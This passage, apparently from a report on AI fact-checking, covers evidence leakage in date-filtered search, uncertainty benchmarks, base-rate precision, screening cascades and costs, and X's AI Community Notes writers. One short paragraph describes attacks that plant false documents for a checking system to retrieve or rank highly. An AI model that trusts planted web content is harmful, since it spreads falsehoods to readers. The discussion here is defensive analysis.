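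A stricter rule is to allow only pages published before the claim. Wu and colleagues set the search engine's date limit to the day before each article appeared. Such limits are unreliable. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence on 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. Even with Google's date filter, searches for 71% of the questions returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and searches for 41% returned a page that gave the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

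Some sites had updated old pages, and others showed recent headlines beside old articles. Leaks were more common for older dates, which is a concern for ZoFia because FakeNewsNet dates from 2018. ZoFia used a third search engine, Brave, so the leak rate for its searches is unknown. The denial from Foxx's representative may have predated the gossip article, since rumours about the couple had circulated for years, but it could also have been a leak.

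Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, estimated how much later evidence raises scores. They removed fact-checking sites from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with web evidence, and worked out when each remaining page appeared. The table gives Qwen3-14B's accuracy in deciding whether a claim was true.

| Claims | Number | Only evidence dated before the claim | All evidence |
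|---|---|---|---|
| Some earlier evidence found | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| No earlier evidence found | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The 3.1-point gain in the first row is the better estimate of the effect of hindsight, because the model had some evidence with or without the later evidence. It is still an upper limit, since the researchers also had to drop pages they couldn't date. On a second dataset, later evidence made almost no difference, because nearly all the evidence predated the claims.

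Filtering pages by date doesn't remove what a model learned in training, which affected GPT-4's verdicts on old Twitter rumours. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using fixed, saved copies of web pages. A benchmark that combined these with claims newer than the model's training text would keep both updated pages and training data from revealing the answers. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) meets the second condition by drawing its questions from news published after the models' training ended.

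### Before any sources exist

In the first hours of a rumour, a search may find nothing useful. If a resident posts a claim about the Ardmouth reservoir before anyone has tested the water, a model can't confirm or refute it from the web and should answer "unverified".

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models say so when the evidence isn't enough to settle a claim. It used 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025, written by OpenAI's o4-mini and checked by people. The 18 models in the main test didn't search for evidence. They were given page titles, sources and dates, with a cutoff three days before the headline, on the day itself, or three days after. For each cutoff, reviewers marked a claim "ambiguous" if the evidence was insufficient.

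Three days before the headline, 84% of the claims were ambiguous. GPT-5.2 had the best macro-F1 at that stage, 0.642, and an accuracy of 81%. Llama 3.3 70B was right only 24% of the time because it kept giving definite verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B was right 79% of the time, and the researchers class it as aware of uncertainty. But it was right only half the time once the evidence was available, so it may answer "ambiguous" too often.

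By the day of the headline, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 76%, and the evidence had settled 2,794 of the claims, only 109 fewer than three days later. Real rumours are harder to judge than these events, which came from Google News and so all had press coverage. A system for rumours would also need to search again as new reports appear.

### Unreliable sources, time and cost

Anyone can publish a page that supports a false story. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that plant false documents where a checking system will find them or make them rank higher in its results. ZoFia has little protection against this because its claim checker's instructions include "Assume the web information is reliable".

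One defence is to prefer trustworthy sources, which current chatbots do to varying degrees. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared four assistants on 100 claims and found that Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited more unreliable ones on sensitive topics. The chatbots' good results in NPR's test suggest that propaganda sites don't usually mislead them, at least when better sources exist. Restricting a search to a list of trusted sites would be safer, but it would miss the council notice or local report needed to check a small story.

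A good source helps only if the model uses it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests models on 225 facts that changed after mid-February 2026 and records how often they answer without opening any of the pages they found.

Searching takes longer than classifying the text alone. ZoFia needs roughly 13 to 28 calls to a language model for each article, depending on the number of claims and the length of the debate, while a fine-tuned BERT needs none. But the alternative is often a human check, which is much slower. *Fact-check?* (2026) covers 29,294 posts on X that users had asked Grok about. Grok took a median of 59 seconds to reply. Community Notes, which are corrections written by volunteers, had appeared on only 968 of those posts, typically 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. The comparison covers only speed, and Grok was one of the chatbots whose answers Full Fact found unreliable.

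## Screening posts at scale: error rates, cost and human review

Speed matters most to platforms, which have to sort a constant stream of posts. Nearly all of these posts are true, harmless or not factual claims, but in most experiments so far, a quarter to a half of the test items were fake. When false items are much rarer, the same detector raises far more false alarms for every falsehood it catches.

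### How rare falsehoods change the result

Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day and 1% of them, or 10,000, are false. A detector with 85% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would correctly flag 8,500 false posts and wrongly flag 99,000 of the other 990,000, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. With the same recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag 9,900 posts, and about 46% of its flags would be right.

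In general,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the base rate (the share of false items in the stream), r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate.

The problem doesn't show up on a balanced test. On 100 false and 100 true items, the same detector would catch 85 of the false ones and wrongly flag 10 of the true ones, for a precision of 89% and a macro-F1 of 0.875. Accuracy is also misleading, because the detector is right on 90% of the million posts, while a program that never flagged anything would be right on 99%.

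When false posts are rare, the ranking of two models can reverse. On the English celebrity news, Hu and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT had a much better macro-F1 than DeepSeek V3. BERT caught about 59% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 8% of the real items, while DeepSeek caught about 21% and wrongly flagged about three of the 1,024 real items. But if only 1% of posts were false, about 7% of the posts BERT flagged would actually be false, compared with about 42% of those DeepSeek flagged. The DeepSeek figure is very uncertain because it rests on about three errors, and BERT might do as well if it flagged only its most confident cases.

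### How much content is false

The best measurements cover contested topics rather than whole platforms. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 in French, Spanish, Polish and Slovak, found by searching for around 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Professional fact-checkers labelled 500 of these posts per platform and country, sampled with probability proportional to their views.

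About 25% of the sampled posts on TikTok contained false or misleading claims, compared with 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn. These figures describe what people see when they look at the sampled topics, whereas screening requires the share of all posts that are false.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) analysed the project's first sample, from spring 2025, and showed that the share of false posts depends heavily on which posts are counted. On TikTok, the share was 20.1% when they counted only false, credible and unverifiable posts, but 11.2% when they counted every post in the sample, including irrelevant ones. Counted the second way, the share ranged from 0.7% to 11.2% across platforms. Keywords had already narrowed the sample to risky topics, so the share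 for a whole platform is probably lower still, and 1% is a reasonable guess.

The table gives the share of correct flags for a detector with 85% recall.

| Share of posts that are false | 10% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 1% | 8% | 46% |
| 11% (X, contested topics) | 51% | 91% |
| 25% (TikTok, contested topics) | 74% | 97% |

Restricting a detector to contested topics helps as much as greatly improving the detector. A topic filter is also easier to build than a fake-news detector, because a post's topic is usually obvious from its text.

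### Screening in steps

Checking every post carefully would be expensive, so developers use a cascade. A cheap model checks every post and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model, which may search the web. People decide the remaining cases. Developers can also add branches, such as sending long articles to a model with a larger context window.

In the worked example, the first step passes on 107,500 posts, of which 8,500 are false. Suppose the second step has 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, close to the 91.5% accuracy that the search-based system ZoFia reached on PolitiFact. It passes on 7,650 false posts and 9,900 true ones. People then review 17,550 posts, 44% of which are false.

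This assumes the two steps make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flagged the same sensational but true stories, and half of the first step's false alarms passed the second, reviewers would receive about 57,000 posts and only 13% would be false. The second model should therefore use information the first one lacked, such as search results, instead of judging the wording again.

The first step should miss few of the posts it is meant to catch, even if that means more false alarms, because later steps can remove false alarms but never receive the posts it fails to flag.

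### What it costs

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model meant for tasks such as classification, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, cost $2 and $10. Web searches cost $10 per thousand.

The costs in the table are based on a 400-token prompt and a 10-token answer for each post in the first step. In the second step, each post needs one search, 10,000 input tokens (mostly search results) and 500 output tokens. A reviewer takes five minutes per post and earns $20 an hour.

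| Step | Posts a day | Cost per post | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, no search | 1,000,000 | $0.000045 | $45 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with one search | 107,500 | $0.035 | $3,763 |
| Human reviewer | 17,550 | $1.67 | $29,250 |

The first step is so cheap that cost is no longer a strong reason to fine-tune a small encoder. Google charges more for its small models, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would still process the million posts for $115. An encoder still has the advantages that it runs on the platform's own machines, returns a probability for every post and can learn the platform's rules from examples. None of the experiments described earlier tested Haiku 5.5 on fake news, so a developer would have to measure its error rates before relying on it.

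Without the filter, searching for every post would cost $35,000 a day. Human reviewers account for nearly 90% of the cascade's cost, and a proper fact-check often takes much longer than five minutes. A better second model can therefore save money even at a higher price. Using Claude Opus 5.5, at twice Sonnet's token prices, would add about $2,700 a day. If it halved the false-alarm rate at that step, reviewers would have 4,950 fewer posts to check, saving $8,250.

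### Setting the threshold

The developer chooses the probability above which a classifier flags a post. If a missed falsehood does harm m and a false alarm does harm a, flagging a post does less expected harm than not flagging it when the probability that the post is false exceeds a / (a + m). When a flag only sends the post to a reviewer, a miss might be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 0.1. When a flag deletes the post automatically, that ratio might be reversed, and the threshold would be 0.9.

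This rule requires probabilities that reflect how common fake posts are in the stream. A classifier trained on equal numbers of real and fake items gives probabilities suited to a stream that is half fake. To correct for this, the developer converts its output to odds and multiplies by the odds of falsehood in the stream. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With a base rate of 1%, the corrected odds are 9 × (1/99), or about 0.09, and the probability is about 0.08. A post with an output of 0.9 is therefore very probably real. Automatic deletion at a corrected probability of 0.9 would require an output above 0.9989, and few classifiers are reliable at that level of precision.

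A simpler approach is to rank posts by score and send reviewers as many of the top posts as they can handle. This makes the correction unnecessary, because it would not change the ranking. Wei and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers measure how much risk a detector removes within a fixed budget, rather than its accuracy.

Prompted models usually return a label without a usable probability. A developer can estimate one by running the same prompt several times and counting how often each label comes back, but this costs several times as much.

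### Drift and retraining

New stories bring new vocabulary, and fine-tuned detectors often do little better than guessing on unfamiliar sources and subjects. An election or an epidemic also raises the share of false posts, so a threshold chosen beforehand may no longer work.

Reviewers' decisions show how many flags are right, but not how many false posts the detector misses. To estimate that, someone has to label a random sample of the posts it passed over. In the worked example, the first step leaves 1,500 false posts among 892,500. A random sample of a thousand would contain fewer than two of them on average, and finding a hundred would take about 60,000 checks. Sampling more heavily from posts that scored just below the threshold, then correcting for the uneven sampling, is more efficient.

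Retraining only on reviewers' decisions has a related weakness. The new training data contain only posts that the old detector flagged, so they would leave out any kind of falsehood it always missed. Random samples and corrections from outside fact-checkers also help here.

A developer can adapt a prompted model without retraining it by adding recent examples to the prompt. X does this in its own system.

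### Ranking rumours by their replies

Reviewers also need to know which rumours to check first. Stance classification can help, because false rumours tend to attract more denials. A system could prioritise rumours that have a fast-growing audience and a high share of replies denying or questioning them. Early replies to the Ardmouth rumour, such as "Who told you this?", could bring it to a reporter's attention before the laboratory had tested the water.

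Denials among the replies are a fairly weak sign that a rumour is false. In Yang and colleagues' Twitter data, the share of denials was about 12% for false rumours and 6% for true ones. At those rates, if replies were independent, 6 denials in 50 replies would be about 3.5 times as likely for a false rumour as for a true one. If a stance classifier found only 60% of the denials and mislabelled 5% of the other replies as denials, the expected shares would be 11.6% and 8.3%, and 6 apparent denials in 50 would be only about 1.5 times as likely for a false rumour. Replies aren't actually independent, since people copy each other and organised groups can flood a true story with denials.

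This is good enough to prioritise posts for review, but far too weak to decide whether a rumour is true. Counting direct requests for a check needs no classifier, and X relies heavily on these requests.

### X's AI note writers

Community Notes, which began as a pilot in 2021, lets volunteers write corrections and rate each other's. X shows a note publicly only if people who normally disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI accounts that propose notes through a public interface, but human raters still decide which notes appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by the engineers who run the programme, describes the system.

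X groups candidate posts into four feeds by how strongly users have signalled doubt. The smallest holds about 430 posts a day, each with several formal requests for a note. The largest holds about 24,000 and includes posts with weaker signals, such as a reply asking X's chatbot "@grok is this true?", which counts as a query in stance classification.

Waiting for stronger signals delays screening and reduces coverage. The median post reached the smallest feed about ten hours after publication and the largest after about three. The smallest feed contained 24% of the posts that later received a helpful note written by a human, and the largest contained 73%.

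X's own AI account system, the Community Writer, is a cascade:

1. A small neural network predicts from a post's text, author and engagement whether it will end up with a helpful note.
2. Two versions of the language model Grok search the web and X, then draft notes or decline to.
3. Further models reject drafts that seem unhelpful or badly sourced. One of them receives the 100 most recent helpful notes and the 100 most recent failures in its prompt, so that the system doesn't repeat a mistake.
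4. Volunteers rate the notes that X submits. A simple statistical model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

The table follows posts from the largest feed through these steps between 2 and 29 June 2026.

| Step | Posts | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 | |
| Passed by the first filter | 116,649 | 17% |
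| Note drafted | 76,787 | 66% |
| Note submitted | 8,981 | 12% |
| Note rated helpful | 946 | 11% |

The first filter removed 83% of the posts, but these included about a quarter of the posts in the feed that had a helpful note by a human. The filter was trained to predict whether a post received a helpful note, whoever wrote it, rather than whether the post was false. A false post that divided raters along political lines was labelled as not needing a note, so the filter probably learns to skip some of the most contested falsehoods.

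According to its operators, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes in June and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of all ratings. The number of helpful notes a day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. These figures measure approval and output, and the paper doesn't check whether the notes were accurate.

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the American think tank R Street, found that 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all Community Notes on X between September 2025 and March 2026. Raters found 18% of these notes helpful, more than double the rate for notes by people. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI accounts wrote half of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

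DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that X itself ran most of the AI note writing. In September 2026, six accounts powered by the Community Writer wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all helpful notes. Counting deleted notes, about 9% of their notes were rated helpful, which is in line with other leading AI accounts and below some of the most prolific human writers. This rate is half of R Street's, perhaps because the later accounts draw on larger feeds with fewer misleading posts, and because R Street may have treated deleted notes differently.

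Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer has the same access and quotas as any outside account. DiResta replies that X can run its own models and search its own posts for free, while others have to pay. Both can be true. The Community Writer drafted notes for about 240,000 posts in June, including second attempts. At the 3.5 cents per post worked out above, that would cost an outsider about $8,400. The real cost would probably be higher, because X's system generates up to six drafts per post and checks them repeatedly.

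The process is still limited by how much people can review, as in the cost example. A Community Note effectively needs ten ratings before it can appear, and in October 2026, 88% of all notes still lacked enough ratings or agreement for a decision. Engadget's article *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reports that in February X began testing a format in which Grok drafts a note on request and contributors refine it.

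### A small bot for an election

DiResta, who studies online rumours, built an AI note writer for the 2026 American midterm elections and approved each note before it went to raters. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes two obstacles that benchmarks don't capture.

The bot's first problem was access to evidence. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and officials often answer rumours on social media, where the bot couldn't read their posts without paying. It had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat the information. When something had just happened, nobody had investigated it yet.

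Notes also needed enough agreement among raters to appear. During the Los Angeles mayoral race, influencers presented routine updates to the Associated Press vote count as evidence of fraud. The news agency, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and both people and AI accounts proposed notes correcting it, but none won enough agreement.

### Removing, labelling or demoting

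A platform can delete a post it believes to be false, attach a label or note, or show it to fewer people. People disagree about these options partly over error rates and partly over who should have the power to decide.

People who favour removal argue that a correction arrives too late, because a false medical claim can hurt someone within hours, and that a label leaves the claim in circulation. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, note that missed falsehoods let harm grow, while false alarms erode users' trust. They also mention the chilling effect, in which people stop posting lawful things because they fear that software will punish them. In the worked example, automatically deleting everything the first detector flagged would remove 99,000 legitimate posts a day, and 9,900 even with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Automatic removal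 is defensible only for narrow cases with very high precision, such as exact copies of a claim that fact-checkers have already debunked.

Labels keep the speech available and give readers a reason to doubt it. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. DiResta has supported crowdsourced notes since 2022 because they can persuade people who distrust professional fact-checkers. But requiring raters to agree leaves many partisan falsehoods uncorrected, as in Los Angeles. DiResta also argues that by writing most of the notes itself, X has taken back much of the power it promised to give users. The raters' veto is still an important limit, but X's choice of posts determines much of what they rate.

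Supporters of demotion start from the fact that platforms already decide what spreads. Science Feedback found that accounts on X that repeatedly share falsehoods get about ten times as much engagement per post as credible accounts with similar followings. Demotion reduces that advantage while leaving the posts online. It also suits posts that contain no checkable falsehood. About 32% of the sampled posts on X were false, abusive or "borderline" (feeding a misleading narrative without an outright false claim), and only about 11% were false. Opponents object that people can contest a deletion or a label but may never learn that a ranking system has hidden their post.

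European rules favour demoting and labelling misleading posts. Signatories of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation commit to reducing the spread of misleading content, stopping its producers from earning money and working with fact-checkers. Signing is voluntary, but since July 2025 regulators have been able to use the code to judge whether a platform meets its legal duties. In the United States, by contrast, Meta has replaced its fact-checking partnerships with user-written notes. According to Indicator's *Briefing*, neither Meta nor TikTok publishes data about its notes as X does, so outsiders can't easily check how well the notes work.

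### Whose posts the errors fall on

When a detector has the same error rates in two languages, a larger share of its flags will be wrong in the language where false posts are rarer. In the spring 2025 sample, 17.5% of French posts and 5.0% of Spanish ones were false. With 85% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate in both languages, 64% of the French flags would be right but only 31% of the Spanish ones, so Spanish users whose posts were flagged would have good reason to think the detector worked badly.

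Error rates also differ across languages. Xiong and colleagues identify detection across languages as a serious gap, and the multilingual stance encoder trained on English replies did worse in most other languages. A platform that sets one threshold from English data may therefore miss more falsehoods in smaller languages, raise more false alarms there, or both. Measuring this requires labelled posts and reviewers in every language, which is expensive.

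If one political side shared more false posts in some period, a detector with equal error rates for both sides would flag that side more often. The number of flags alone therefore can't show whether the detector is biased. A fairer test compares how often the detector flags true posts from each side and how often it misses false ones. Detectors trained on publisher labels are especially suspect, because they may flag accurate stories written in the style of an unreliable outlet.

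That test still needs people to decide which posts are true, and the two sides may disagree about the reviewers. Platforms could have reviewers with different politics label the same posts independently, publish how often they agree, and let outsiders inspect the decisions. Wei and colleagues call for human review that others can audit, though an audit can't make the reviewers agree.
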